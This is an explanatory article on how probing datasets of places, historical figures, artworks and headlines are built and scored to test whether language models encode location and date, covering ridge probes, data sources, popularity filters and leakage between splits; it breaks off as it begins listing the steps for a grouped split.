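# Building datasets of places, people, artworks and news for probing what language models know about location and date

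## How a probing dataset of places, people and events works

A probing dataset is a table of examples with known answers, which researchers use to find out what information a language model holds. For questions of location and date, each row pairs the name of a place, person, work or event with coordinates or a date. A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. That text often mentions places and dates, and researchers want to know whether the numbers the model computes for a name contain information about the location or date associated with it. They run each name through the model, save those numbers, and fit a simple predictor, called a probe, to estimate the location or date from them. If the probe predicts well for names that were not used to fit it, the numbers contain that information.

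Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) released six datasets of this kind in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, and later studies reuse them. In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, Belinkov (2021) writes a probe's score as a function of the probe, the model, the model's training data and the probing dataset. Changing the list of names can therefore change the score even when the model stays the same.

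### From a name to an error

Each row of a probing dataset contains an entity and a label. An entity is any named place, person, work or event, and a newspaper headline counts as one too. The label is the known value that the probe must predict. In Gurnee and Tegmark's world dataset, for example, the entity "Caspian Sea" has a label of roughly 42 degrees north and 51 degrees east. This label is a simplification, because it reduces a lake some 1,200 km long to one point near the middle.

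A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. A program that comes with the model, called a tokenizer, first splits the name into these tokens. "Caspian" might become two or three fragments while "Sea" stays whole. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) found that 97% of the names he examined span more than one token with the tokenizer of Pythia, a family of open research models, and that the median is three. With Llama-2, the family of Meta models that Gurnee and Tegmark mainly studied, a special start token precedes the name. A short prompt, such as a question about latitude and longitude, may also come before the name.

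The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. At each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes in information from earlier tokens. The vector at a given layer and token is called the activation. The smallest Llama-2 model has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation, while the largest has 8,192 numbers in each activation.

Researchers usually save the activation at the last token of the name, because only that position can draw on the whole name. At layer 0, before any attention, the vector for "Sea" is the same in "Caspian Sea" and "Black Sea", so no probe could tell the two apart. A probe can distinguish them only after attention in later layers adds information from "Caspian" or "Black". Gurnee and Tegmark save one activation per entity at every layer. For the world dataset, each layer of the smallest model therefore yields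 a table of 39,585 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 162 million numbers.

The probe turns activations into labels. It is usually a ridge regression, that is, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights:

Ŵ = argmin_W ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖² = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

- A is the table of activations, with one row for each training entity and one column for each number in the activation.
- Y holds the labels in the same row order, in two columns for places (latitude and longitude) and one for dates.
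- W is a table of weights, one for each pairing of an activation number with a label column. Ŵ is the W that makes the expression smallest.
- ‖Y − AW‖² is the sum of the squared differences between labels and predictions.
- ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and λ sets how heavily it counts.
- I is the identity matrix, with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The sign ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns, and ⁻¹ inverts it.

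With a single activation number per entity, the right-hand side reduces to AᵀY divided by AᵀA + λ. Suppose two entities have activations of 1 and 2 and labels of 10 and 20. Then AᵀY is 50 and AᵀA is 5. A λ of 0 gives a weight of 10, which reproduces both labels exactly, while a λ of 5 gives a weight of 5, which reproduces neither. The penalty is useful when there are thousands of weights, which could otherwise fit accidental patterns in the training rows, though in this small example it only worsens the fit.

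Gurnee and Tegmark choose λ by leave-one-out cross-validation. For each candidate value, they measure how well a probe fitted to all but one of the training rows predicts the omitted row, and they keep the value with the smallest error. An algebraic shortcut for ridge regression lets them compute these errors without fitting thousands of separate probes. The printed formula has no constant term, but Barenholtz adds one so that the weights don't also have to account for the typical death year.

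To predict the Caspian's latitude, the probe multiplies each of the 4,096 numbers in the lake's activation by a corresponding weight and adds up the products. It predicts longitude the same way, with a different set of weights. Suppose the sums are 45 and 47. The probe has missed by 3 degrees of latitude and 4 of longitude. The squared error is 3² + 4² = 25, and the distance on the ground is about 460 km. The predicted point is still close to the lake's north-western shore.

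Degrees are a slightly awkward unit for the regression. A degree of longitude spans 111 km at the equator but only 83 km at the latitude of the Caspian Sea, yet the regression treats them alike. Longitude also jumps from 180 to −180 at the 180th meridian, so the labels for Fiji (about 178) and Samoa (about −172) differ by 350 even though the two are only about ten degrees apart.

### Scoring the predictions

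A single error tells little, so researchers summarise the errors over all the entities on which they test the probe. The commonest summary is R², the share of the labels' variance that the predictions explain:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

In this formula, yᵢ is the true label of entity i, ŷᵢ is the prediction for it, and ȳ is the mean of the true labels. If three people died in 1700, 1800 and 1900, and the probe predicts 1750, 1800 and 1850, the squared errors add up to 5,000 and the squared distances from the mean add up to 20,000, so R² is 0.75. A probe that always predicted 1800 would score 0. One that predicted 1900, 2000 and 2100 would score −5, even though the order and spacing of the deaths would be correct.

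Rank correlation measures only how well the predictions match the order of the labels. Spearman's version replaces each label and each prediction with its rank, then computes the correlation between the two sets of ranks. The score runs from −1 to 1, and both sets of varied predictions in the example, 1750–1800–1850 and 1900–2000–2100, score 1. A high rank correlation with a low R² therefore suggests that the probe orders entities well but gets the scale or the starting point wrong. For places, Gurnee and Tegmark average the correlations for latitude and longitude.

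Both measures ignore how densely the entities are packed. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that a 500 km miss matters far more for a city on the East Coast of the United States than in Siberia. They therefore add the proximity error, the fraction of entities that lie closer to the true point than the prediction does. In a hypothetical dataset of 10,000 places, 800 might lie within 500 km of Philadelphia (including New York, Baltimore, Washington and Boston) and four within 500 km of a town in central Siberia. A 500 km miss would then give a proximity error of 0.08 for Philadelphia and 0.0004 for the Siberian town. Gurnee and Tegmark actually count the other entities at the positions where the probe puts them, which is why random guessing averages 0.5. A perfect prediction scores 0.

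### Where the names and labels come from

Nobody types in 40,000 coordinates by hand. Many of the rows come from DBpedia and Wikidata, two free databases with close ties to Wikipedia.

DBpedia extracts its content from Wikipedia. Most of a Wikipedia article is running text, but many articles also have coordinates, categories and an infobox, the panel of facts at the top right. DBpedia's software has collected these since 2007 and stores them as statements with a subject, a property and a value. Editors sometimes use different names for the same property, such as "birthplace" in one infobox and "placeofbirth" in another, so volunteers maintain mappings that combine these variants.

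Volunteers and automated programs enter facts directly into Wikidata, and information flows mainly from there to Wikipedia, whose language editions use it for the links between languages and for some infobox entries. The Wikimedia Foundation, which also hosts Wikipedia, launched Wikidata in 2012, and by October 2026 it held more than 123 million items. Each item has a QID, a number that identifies it whatever its name. The singer Elvis Presley is Q303, and the album *Elvis Presley* is Q610926. The QIDs distinguish the two, but the ambiguity returns when a researcher turns the items into a list of names, because a language model gets only the name.

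Both databases answer queries in a language called SPARQL. A query describes a pattern with blanks, such as any lake, its English name, its latitude and its longitude. The result is a table with a row for each matching lake and a column for each blank, which is close to the format of a probing dataset. Lakes without recorded coordinates don't match the pattern, so they are left out without a warning.

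The same query also returns many places that hardly any text mentions. A probe might place one such village 3,000 km from its true position. If the village never appeared in the model's training text, the model could not have learned its location, and the error is not evidence of how the model represents the places it did learn. Dataset builders therefore filter out obscure entities, for example by dropping those whose Wikipedia pages drew few views. Page views serve as a popularity proxy, a measurable stand-in for how often the name appeared in the training text.

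### Keeping the test set apart

Researchers fit the probe and choose λ on some of the rows, the training set, and compute the scores on the rest, the test set. A probe with thousands of weights can memorise much of its training set, as Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge of theirs, so a good score on those rows would prove very little.

Leakage is information shared by training and test rows that lets a probe score well without the knowledge being tested. For example, if one building of a university is in the training set and another in the test set, the probe can locate the second by its resemblance to the first.

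A grouped split keeps related entries together, either all in training or all in test. A block holdout goes further by leaving a whole country, period or entity type out of training. Researchers faced the problem of overlap between training and test data before they built datasets of places. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) tested whether probes could recover grammatical properties such as the tense of a sentence's main verb, and made sure that no word carrying the property appeared in both training and test.

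Another safeguard, which Belinkov credits to John Hewitt and Percy Liang, is to train the probe on random labels, which it can learn only by memorising. The probe's selectivity is its score on real labels minus its score on random ones. Linear probes tend to have high selectivity and more flexible probes low selectivity, which is one reason to prefer ridge regression. The control works best for words that recur. In a list where each name occurs once, memorising one name's random label doesn't help the probe predict the next name's label, so the control would fail to detect leakage between siblings.

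### The six datasets

The datasets of Gurnee and Tegmark range from the whole world down to one city, and from 3,000 years down to a single decade.

| Dataset | Entities | Label | Raw source | Example |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
| World | 39,585 | Latitude and longitude | DBpedia | Caspian Sea |
| USA | 29,997 | Latitude and longitude | DBpedia and census data | Fenway Park |
| New York City | 19,838 | Latitude and longitude | The city's open data | Borden Avenue Bridge |
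| Historical figures | 37,539 | Year of death, 1000 BC to AD 2000 | A public dataset of notable people | Dante Alighieri |
| Artworks (songs, films, books) | 31,321 | Release date, 1950 to 2020 | DBpedia | Stephen King's It |
| Headlines | 28,389 | Publication date, 2010 to 2020 | *New York Times* archive | Pilgrims, Fewer and Socially Distanced, Arrive in Mecca for Annual Hajj |

The datasets have 186,669 rows in total but fewer distinct entries, because the USA dataset reuses American landmarks from the world dataset. Gurnee and Tegmark presented the work at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2024. The Llama-2 and Pythia models they probed are now several generations old, but the names and labels do not depend on any model, so in 2026 Barenholtz could rerun the world and historical figures datasets with the original training and test split.

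### Decodable information and used information

A successful probe shows that a simple predictor can decode information about place or time from a model's activations, but not that the model uses this information when it produces text. Belinkov attributes this gap to the procedure, in which researchers freeze the trained model and then fit the probe without using the model's own predictions.

Ravichander and colleagues showed that a probe can recover information a network does not need for its task. They trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so that tense could not help with any decision. A probe still recovered tense from the sentence vectors of one such network with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The accuracy was 82.9% for the same network trained on an ordinary sample of equal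 size. Much of the information came from pretrained word vectors. When a network of this type started from random word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy fell to about 61%.

Testing what information a model uses requires an intervention, in which researchers change something inside the model and observe the output. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) did this with small networks that had learned to close nested brackets in the right order. A probe could read off how many brackets were open at each point, but deleting the directions it had found barely affected performance. Blocking the attention link from a closing bracket to its partner lowered accuracy by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.014 for a random link. Other interventions in the study suggest that the deleted information does help to set up that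 link, so the small effect of deleting it doesn't show that the information is unused. These two-layer networks may also be a poor guide to large ones.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes a similar mismatch for a probe that separates true statements from false ones in a language model. The study splits the probe's direction into finer features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many simpler parts, and then switches features off. When features were chosen by how they activate as well as how closely they line up with the probe, switching them off changed the model's behaviour in 17.6% of cases. Switching off the features that lined up best with the probe changed it only about a third as often.

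Gurnee and Tegmark state the limitation, and they also ran interventions. In one, they held a single neuron whose activity follows release dates at a series of fixed values while the smallest Llama-2 model completed sentences saying that a famous song, film or book "was written in 19…". The predicted next digits changed for all three works. This is good evidence that the neuron influences the dates the model writes, but a test of one neuron and three titles cannot settle whether the model also relies on the directions that a probe finds across 31,321 artworks.

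## Places of the world and the United States, filtered by page views

The world dataset is the largest of the six. Gurnee and Tegmark queried DBpedia for places, matched each place to its Wikipedia article, looked up the article's page views, and dropped places with few views. The United States dataset reuses part of the world dataset and adds counties, cities, zip codes and colleges.

### Three queries

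DBpedia sorts its entries into classes, and Gurnee and Tegmark ran a separate query for each of three kinds of place: populated places such as cities and provinces, natural places such as lakes and mountains, and structures such as bridges and railway stations. Each query returned the place's name, location, country and Wikipedia article. Their paper doesn't print the queries, but one for natural places could look like this:

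```
SELECT ?name ?lat ?long ?country ?article
WHERE {
  ?place a dbo:NaturalPlace ;
         rdfs:label ?name ;
         geo:lat ?lat ;
         geo:long ?long ;
         foaf:isPrimaryTopicOf ?article .
  OPTIONAL { ?place dbo:country ?country }
  FILTER (lang(?name) = "en")
}
```

Words that begin with a question mark are the blanks, and the first line lists the ones that become columns of the result. The letter "a" means "is a member of the class". The OPTIONAL line keeps a lake in the result even if DBpedia has no country for it, and the FILTER line keeps only English names. Replacing the class with dbo:PopulatedPlace or dbo:ArchitecturalStructure gives the other two queries.

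A query like this returns one row for each combination of matching values, so one place can take up several rows. If DBpedia lists five countries for the Caspian Sea, the lake appears in five rows. Coordinates cause a worse problem, because a place with two recorded latitudes and two recorded longitudes produces four rows, two of which combine the latitude of one point with the longitude of the other. DBpedia also stores latitude and longitude together as a single value, and querying that value avoids the false points. With either query, the builder has to remove duplicates before going further.

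### Five thousand views in three years

Gurnee and Tegmark then used the link to each place's Wikipedia article to match it to Wikipedia's page-view statistics. The link is unique, while a name like "Georgia" could mean either the country or the American state. They added up each article's views from 2018 to 2020 and removed every place with fewer than 5,000.

Those three years had 1,096 days, so the cutoff is about 4.6 views a day. This low cutoff removes hamlets and minor streams but keeps thousands of places that most people have never heard of.

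The 5,000-view cutoff applies to the total, so the timing of the views makes no difference. A village whose article drew 6,000 views in the week of an earthquake, and almost none before or after, would pass. An article created at the start of July 2020 had only 184 days to reach 5,000 views, so it would have needed about 27 a day.

Filtering by page views does not remove all the obscure places. Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge that many entities in their data are still unknown to the models, and that these contaminate the activations. They had no way to identify these entities except by asking the model for facts, which risked invented answers.

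The released world file includes each place's page views, so later researchers can set a stricter cutoff. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) kept only populated places with more than 2.5 million views (about 2,300 a day), 500 times the original cutoff. They tested whether embeddings, the vectors that commercial models return for a piece of text, contain the order of cities from west to east. For each of three stretches of the globe, they used example cities to define a direction among the embeddings and ranked the cities along it.

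Feuerstein and colleagues scored the rankings with Kendall's tau, the share of city pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Tau was 0.788 from Manhattan to Budapest, 0.451 from Budapest to Tokyo and 0.848 from Tokyo across the Pacific to Manhattan. They suggest that the last result may reflect a circular representation of longitude, because that stretch crosses the 180th meridian, where the longitude labels jump from 180° to −180°. But three separate rankings are weak evidence for a circle. The researchers also embedded each city with its country, as in "Manhattan, United States", so some of the order may come from the country names alone. A strict popularity filter can't prevent this, because the country name is part of the model's input.

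### From "Dallas County, Iowa" to "Iowa's Dallas County"

Gurnee and Tegmark faced the same problem in the world dataset, where about a quarter of the names, or nearly 10,000, ended with a state or province, such as "Dallas County, Iowa". Deleting the ending would have made this name ambiguous, because Alabama, Arkansas, Iowa, Missouri and Texas each have a Dallas County. The one in Texas is by far the largest, and if the model's activation for "Dallas County" contained its location, even a perfect probe would miss the Iowa label by about 1,000 km.

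If the ending stays in place, however, the probe receives the activation at "Iowa". It could then learn one position for "Iowa", another for "Ohio" and so on, and score well on counties that the model had no information about.

They solved this by moving the state to the front. In "Iowa's Dallas County", the last token is "County", so the probe can no longer read the state from the state's own token.

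The state is still in the string, however, and attention can carry it to the end of the name. Gurnee and Tegmark report their main scores at 60% of the model's depth, after many layers of attention (about layer 19 of 32 in the smallest Llama-2 model). The centre of Iowa is near 42.0 degrees north and 93.5 degrees west, and Dallas County is near 41.7 north and 94.0 west. A probe that recovered only the word "Iowa" and predicted the state's centre would miss the county by less than 60 km. Dallas County lies near the middle of the state, but even for a county in the north-western corner the error would be under 300 km.

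Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, confirmed that the models received the rewritten forms, and found that letter sequences alone, with no language model, predict locations with an R² of 0.61 for the world and 0.46 for the United States. State names are only one of the clues behind those figures. Scoring places with a region in the name separately from those without one would be a simple way to measure their effect. The test set holds a fifth of the rows, so it should contain about 2,000 of the rewritten names, enough for a reliable comparison.

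Rewriting "Dallas County, Iowa" as "Iowa's Dallas County" may also make the place harder for a model to recognise, because people normally use the first form and the second will have appeared much less often in the models' training data. When Gurnee and Tegmark put names entirely in capitals, the scores fell, which suggests that an unusual written form can have this effect even for familiar places. They did not run the same comparison for the possessive form.

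### Counties, cities and zip codes

The US dataset starts with the American structures and natural places in the world dataset. Gurnee and Tegmark added colleges from another DBpedia query, and counties, cities and zip codes from SimpleMaps, a company that compiles public statistics into ready-made tables. The company's release notes, *Data Releases*, list two government sources, the Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey and the US Geological Survey.

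| Kind of place | Source | Main filter |
|---|---|---|
| Structures and natural places | World dataset | At least 5,000 page views |
| Colleges | DBpedia | Page views, with no separate cutoff given |
| Counties | SimpleMaps | No duplicate names, with one exception |
| Cities | SimpleMaps | At least 500 people; no duplicate names, with the same exception |
| Zip codes | SimpleMaps | Population and density |

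County names in this dataset don't include the state, as in the published example "Riverside County". This makes some names ambiguous, a problem that rewriting had removed from the world dataset. For example, the United States has 31 Washington counties. Gurnee and Tegmark deleted duplicate names, but kept a place if it had at least twice the population of the next largest place with the same name.

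The exception applies to places that are much larger than any other place with the same name, whatever their absolute size. In the 2020 census, Oregon's Washington County had about 600,000 people and the next largest, in Minnesota, had about 268,000, so the Oregon county stays in the dataset and the other 30 are removed. Maryland's Montgomery County had more than a million people, but Pennsylvania's had about 857,000, so every Montgomery County is removed.

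This rule is sensible because the probe needs a name with one clear meaning, but a factor of two is a weak guarantee. The other 30 Washington counties together have more than twice as many people as the one in Oregon. A sentence about "Washington County" in a model's training text may well refer to one of them, so the Oregon label would be wrong under a reasonable reading of the name. A stricter rule could compare the largest place with all its namesakes combined.

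The filter for zip codes (American postal codes) is hard to reconstruct. Gurnee and Tegmark write that they removed zip codes with fewer than 10,000 people, and add in brackets "or with population density greater than 50 and population greater than 2000". Taken literally, this would also remove every well-populated zip code in a city and leave only areas with at least 10,000 people and a density of 50 or less, although the stated aim was to remove sparsely populated places.

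The bracket more probably describes an exception to the removal. On that reading, a zip code stays if it has at least 10,000 people, or if it has more than 2,000 and a density above 50 (the paper gives no unit). The released table can show which reading is correct, because a dense zip code with 4,000 people would be in the dataset only under the second reading.

Zip codes are also unusual because their first digit gives a rough longitude. It stands for a group of states, from 0 in the north-east to 9 on the west coast. Llama-2's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, so the probe receives the activation at the last digit, and attention has to carry over information about the first. A good prediction for 90210 could come from a memory of Beverly Hills or just from the rule that codes starting with 9 are in the west.

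Finally, Gurnee and Tegmark kept only places in Washington D.C. and the 48 states other than Alaska and Hawaii. This makes the test somewhat harder. Honolulu is more than 30 degrees of longitude west of San Francisco, so a few hundred Hawaiian places would have added a lot of variance to the labels, and a probe could have raised its R² just by separating Hawaii from the mainland.

Reusing the released file is safer than rebuilding the dataset, because the sources change. In a November 2023 release, for example, SimpleMaps added 45 populated places, removed six duplicates and revised county names and relationships. According to the notes for that release, the population column for cities gives the population of the whole urban area. This figure can differ from the population within a city's legal boundary, which can change the result of the twofold rule. The world and US datasets also share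 rows, so a researcher who trains a probe on one and tests it on the other must first remove the shared places.

### The Llama-2 scores of 2023

In 2023, Gurnee and Tegmark obtained the following R² values on the test sets. The nonlinear probe is a small neural network with 256 units in its middle layer.

| Llama-2 model | World, linear | World, nonlinear | US, linear | US, nonlinear |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
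| 7 billion parameters | 0.881 | 0.897 | 0.799 | 0.819 |
| 13 billion | 0.896 | 0.916 | 0.825 | 0.824 |
| 70 billion | 0.911 | 0.926 | 0.864 | 0.869 |

The nonlinear probe, a small network, scores at most 0.02 higher than the linear probe, so the linear probe recovers nearly as much. Scores rise with model size in both datasets.

R² measures the models' errors relative to the spread of the labels, which is much wider in the world dataset. The lower R² for the US dataset therefore doesn't show that the models locate American places less precisely than places in general. If longitudes had a standard deviation of 75 degrees in the world dataset and 14 degrees in the US dataset, an R² of 0.911 for longitude alone would mean a typical error (root mean squared error) of 22 degrees for the world, and 0.864 would mean about 5 degrees for the United States.

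In Barenholtz's rerun, the smallest model scored 0.87 on the world dataset, close to the original 0.88. On the roughly 6,000 test places for which he also had a Wikipedia comparison, half the predictions were within about 760 km of the true location. The score is high despite errors of this size because they are small relative to the distances between places around the world.

He also scored a predictor that knows only which country each test place is in and predicts the average position of the training places in that country. Its R² is 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any Llama-2 score in the table. A probe could therefore reach 0.91 by sorting places into countries, with some mistakes, and without any information about where they are inside those countries. The smallest model does have a little of this finer information, since predictions and true positions still correlate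 at 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude after he subtracts the country averages, but it adds almost nothing to the score. A block holdout could test whether the model has information about the layout of the countries themselves.

The difference between countries and cities also appears in the answers of newer models. *GPSBench* (2026) tested fourteen language models, most of them from 2025, on matching coordinates to places. They chose the right country in 59% to 97% of cases, depending on the model, and the right city in 1% to 23%. Unlike probing, this task gives the model the coordinates and requires an answer. Still, scoring a world dataset only with R² would make it hard to distinguish a model that is good at countries from one that is good at cities.

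### An uneven supply of places

A score for the whole world is an average over rows that are very unevenly distributed. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that they took their places only from English Wikipedia, which favours the English-speaking world. The page-view filter probably adds to this bias. It would remove a Vietnamese town with 100,000 readers on Vietnamese Wikipedia but only 3,000 on English Wikipedia.

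Barenholtz assigned 32,603 of the places to five continents, which allows a rough comparison with population. The population figures below are rounded estimates for 2024.

| Continent | Places | Share of places | Population | Places per million people |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Africa | 2,406 | 7% | 1.5 billion | 1.6 |
| Americas | 9,953 | 31% | 1.05 billion | 9.5 |
| Asia | 7,104 | 22% | 4.8 billion | 1.5 |
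| Europe | 9,614 | 29% | 745 million | 13 |
| Oceania | 3,526 | 11% | 46 million | 77 |

These counts omit about 7,000 places. Most of them have no word in the vocabulary of GloVe, a set of static word vectors (one fixed vector per word) that Barenholtz used for comparison. Names from languages rare in English text are the most likely to be missing, so the true shares of Africa and Asia may be somewhat higher, but not by enough to close the gap with Oceania. Oceania has about fifty times as many places per person as Asia, and most of its people live in Australia and New Zealand.

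Other databases also cover the world unevenly. The Oxford Internet Institute mapped the place names in Freebase, which supplied part of Google's Knowledge Graph, and found the fewest per person in Indonesia, one for every 470,000 people. Replacing DBpedia with another general database would not necessarily produce a balanced list.

Gurnee and Tegmark also noticed that the United Kingdom has many more railway stations in their data than any other country. A probe could therefore learn to shift its predictions for anything resembling a station towards Britain. This would hurt predictions for Japanese or Indian stations but help with British ones, and because British stations are just as common in the test set as in training, the overall score could go up. A dataset builder can prevent this by limiting how many entities of one type come from one country, though this makes the dataset smaller.

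### Country names in the training text

The imbalance in the dataset matters more if the models have better information about some countries than others. *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) tested this with 39,504 names from the world dataset, holding out 20% for testing. It put each name into the question "Where is X in the world?" and fitted ridge probes, as Gurnee and Tegmark had done, for eleven families of models, including GPT-2, BERT, Pythia and Llama-2.

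R² rose with model size in every family, and even very small models produced a recognisable map. But BERT-Large, with 336 million parameters, did as well as a Pythia model three times as large. The multilingual models XLM-R and mGPT did worse than comparable models, although their training text should have covered more of the world.

Larger models also have longer activations, which could raise the probe's scores by giving it more numbers to work with. Godey and colleagues tried to rule this out by joining each activation to a copy of itself, and the scores went down slightly. This check can't settle the matter, because duplicating every column in ridge regression has the same effect as halving the penalty λ and gives the probe no additional features. Barenholtz made a more informative comparison by compressing every activation to 300 numbers. R² for latitude fell only from 0.88 to 0.86 for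 the smallest Llama-2 model and from 0.76 to 0.74 for a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. Different activation lengths therefore don't explain the gap between these two models.

Godey and colleagues then looked at how the errors differ from place to place. Within the Pythia family, larger models had smaller errors on every continent, but the differences between continents did not shrink significantly. To summarise the inequality, they used the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes:

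G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2N Σᵢ xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the mean squared error for country i, and N is the number of countries. The coefficient is 0 if all countries have the same error and approaches 1 if one country has all of it. The formula in their paper omits the 2, which doubles the value but doesn't change whether it rises or falls. The coefficient increased with model size for both countries and continents, and they conclude that larger models are more geographically biased.

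That conclusion depends on measuring inequality in relative terms. If two countries have errors of 100 and 300, the coefficient is 0.25. If a larger model reduces the errors to 20 and 100, the coefficient rises to 0.33, even though both errors are smaller and the gap between them has fallen from 200 to 80. So the result shows that the well-predicted countries improved by a larger proportion, but the others may also have improved.

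To find out where the differences come from, they searched for country names in 3.5 million documents from the Pile, Pythia's training data. They found 15 million mentions, covering 98% of the countries in the dataset. They searched for countries rather than individual places because many place names are also ordinary words. For example, Fully is a town in Switzerland, but a search for it would mostly find the adverb.

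Errors were smaller for places in countries whose names appeared more often, but the correlation was mild and, for the smallest Pythia model, not statistically significant. Errors were also larger in the south than in the north, though this correlation weakened slowly as the models grew. A place's population made no difference, which is a little surprising because a country's population correlates at 0.52 with how often its name occurs in the text.

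These results fit the idea that models learn more about countries they read more about, but they could also have two other causes. Countries that English text mentions often are likely to have more rows in a list taken from English Wikipedia, so the probe trains on more examples from them. Ridge regression also tends to pull uncertain predictions towards the average of the training labels, which lies in the northern hemisphere. Places far from that average will have larger errors even if the model's information about them is equally good.

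The map of errors for one Pythia model gives some support to the second explanation. Godey and colleagues report poor predictions for Oceania, South Asia and South America. Oceania has more rows than Africa, so a shortage of rows can't be the main reason for its poor predictions. But Oceania is at the far edge of the range of longitudes, while Africa, which is not on their list, is near the middle. Training the probe on the same number of places from each country would remove the imbalance in rows, and comparing countries at similar distances from the average would reduce the effect of the pull towards it. If the errors still followed the number of mentions after both changes, the case for the training text as the cause would be much stronger.

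## New York City places and splits grouped by complex

For New York City, Gurnee and Tegmark replaced DBpedia with a list that the city government keeps for its own use. Its 19,838 places lie within about 50 km of one another, so a probe needs much finer information to tell them apart than it does for places around the world. The list also includes many places that few people outside their neighbourhood know. Many entries are buildings on a shared site, which can easily cause leakage between splits.

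### The city's points of interest

Gurnee and Tegmark took the list from the city's open-data website in July 2023. The catalogue entry, NYC OpenData's *CommonPlace*, describes it as a compilation of what city agencies consider points of interest. NYC DOITT, the city's information technology department, defines an entry as any location that people can refer to by name, with or without an address. The file belongs to a street database that also supports emergency dispatch. Because dispatchers need to find a small church as quickly as Yankee Stadium, a place's fame has little effect on whether it is listed.

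Most of the entries are schools, places of worship, transport facilities, important roads and bridges, government buildings and public housing. The raw file also included the positions of many buoys in the waterways around the city, which Gurnee and Tegmark removed. A language model is unlikely to have read anything about an individual buoy.

The file changes over time, so rebuilding the dataset from the source requires the 2023 version. According to NYC OpenData, the city keeps older versions and provides them on request. A copy of the November 2024 version, City of New York's *CommonPlace*, has 20,601 rows and 21 columns, including the name, a borough code, the type of facility and a complex identifier.

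### Scores without a popularity filter

Gurnee and Tegmark don't describe filtering the New York places by popularity. The linear probe's R² on these places was 0.219 for the smallest Llama-2 model, 0.237 for the middle one and 0.359 for the largest, the lowest of the six datasets. They had expected low scores because most of the places are relatively obscure.

Obscure places make a low score hard to interpret. Suppose a model's training data mentions only a third of the places, and the probe reaches an R² of 0.66 on those and predicts the average position for all the others. If the two groups are equally spread out, the overall R² is 0.22. A model whose training data mentions every place could get the same score if it encodes their locations only roughly. The improvement with model size is also ambiguous, because the largest model may encode locations more precisely or its training data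 may mention more of the places.

Unknown places also interfere with fitting the probe, because their activations contain little information about their labels. A larger penalty λ stops the probe from memorising them, but it also shrinks the weights that help with the known places. This may be why the nonlinear probe, which has more than a million weights and can memorise more, did worse than the linear one at all three sizes (0.204, 0.230 and 0.312).

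These scores correspond to a modest reduction in error compared with always guessing the average position. If the places have a standard deviation of 9 km in each direction, that guess has a typical error of 9 km per direction. An R² of 0.219 means a typical error of 8.0 km, and 0.359 means 7.2 km.

One possible cause of low scores is that a name such as "City Hall" could refer to buildings in many cities. Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by adding a prompt with a question about where in New York City the place was, and the scores changed little or not at all. They did not run a comparable test for obscurity, another possible cause. A later study could match the names to Wikipedia articles and score the places with many page views separately, or use the facility column to compare, say, bridges with public housing.

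### Buildings that belong together

Geosupport is New York City's address-lookup software. A chapter in its guide, *III.6 Unconventional Geographic Feature Names*, defines a complex as a group of related features at one site, such as Lincoln Center or City College. City College's Shepard Hall is a "constituent entity" of its complex, and a place that stands alone, like the Empire State Building, is a "simplex". The guide's glossary, *Glossary of Term And Acronyms*, also lists airports, housing projects and hospital campuses as examples of complexes.

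In the points-of-interest file, locations in the same complex, such as New York University or LaGuardia Airport, share an identifier. Gurnee and Tegmark used this identifier to put all the locations in a complex on the same side of the split.

A random split would have separated most of them. Suppose each row has an 80% chance of going into training and a 20% chance of going into test, and consider a test building from a complex with k buildings. It has no sibling in training only if all k − 1 of its siblings also went into test, which has a probability of 0.2^(k−1). The probability of at least one sibling in training is therefore

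P = 1 − 0.2^(k−1)

| Buildings in the complex (k) | Chance of at least one sibling in training | Average number of siblings in training |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 0.998 | 3.2 |
| 10 | over 0.999999 | 7.2 |

So even with pairs of buildings, four out of five test buildings would have their sibling in training.

### Recognising LaGuardia without knowing where it is

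Suppose the file contains five buildings whose names all begin with "LaGuardia Airport": two terminals, a control tower, a hangar and a garage. A random split puts the hangar in the test set and the other four in training.

Attention carries information from "LaGuardia" to the last token of each name, so the five activations share a component. The training labels for the four other buildings are all close to 40.77 degrees north and 73.87 degrees west, and the probe can learn weights that map this component to those coordinates. Because the hangar's activation also contains the component, the probe predicts a point at the airport.

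If the prediction misses by 0.5 km in each direction, the squared error in each direction is 0.25 km². Places with a standard deviation of 9 km have a variance of 81 km², so R² for buildings like this one would be 1 − 0.25/81 = 0.997.

The model only needed to provide the fact that the five names share a word, because the probe got the location entirely from the training labels. The probe would do equally well if someone replaced "LaGuardia" with an invented word in all five names, or moved all five labels to Staten Island.

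The effect on the whole dataset could be large. Suppose 60% of the places belong to complexes of five and the rest stand alone, and a model has no geographical information, but a probe can still recognise every complex. With a random split, the probe would have an R² of about 0.997 on places in complexes and 0 on the rest. Its overall R² would be about 0.6, much higher than the 0.359 of the largest Llama-2 model. With a grouped split, the same probe would score about 0.

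A researcher can test for leakage directly by giving each complex one random location, shared by all its buildings, and training the probe on these locations instead of random labels for individual names. A test-set score clearly above zero would show that the split lets the probe use other buildings in the same complex.

### Making a grouped split

The procedure has six steps:

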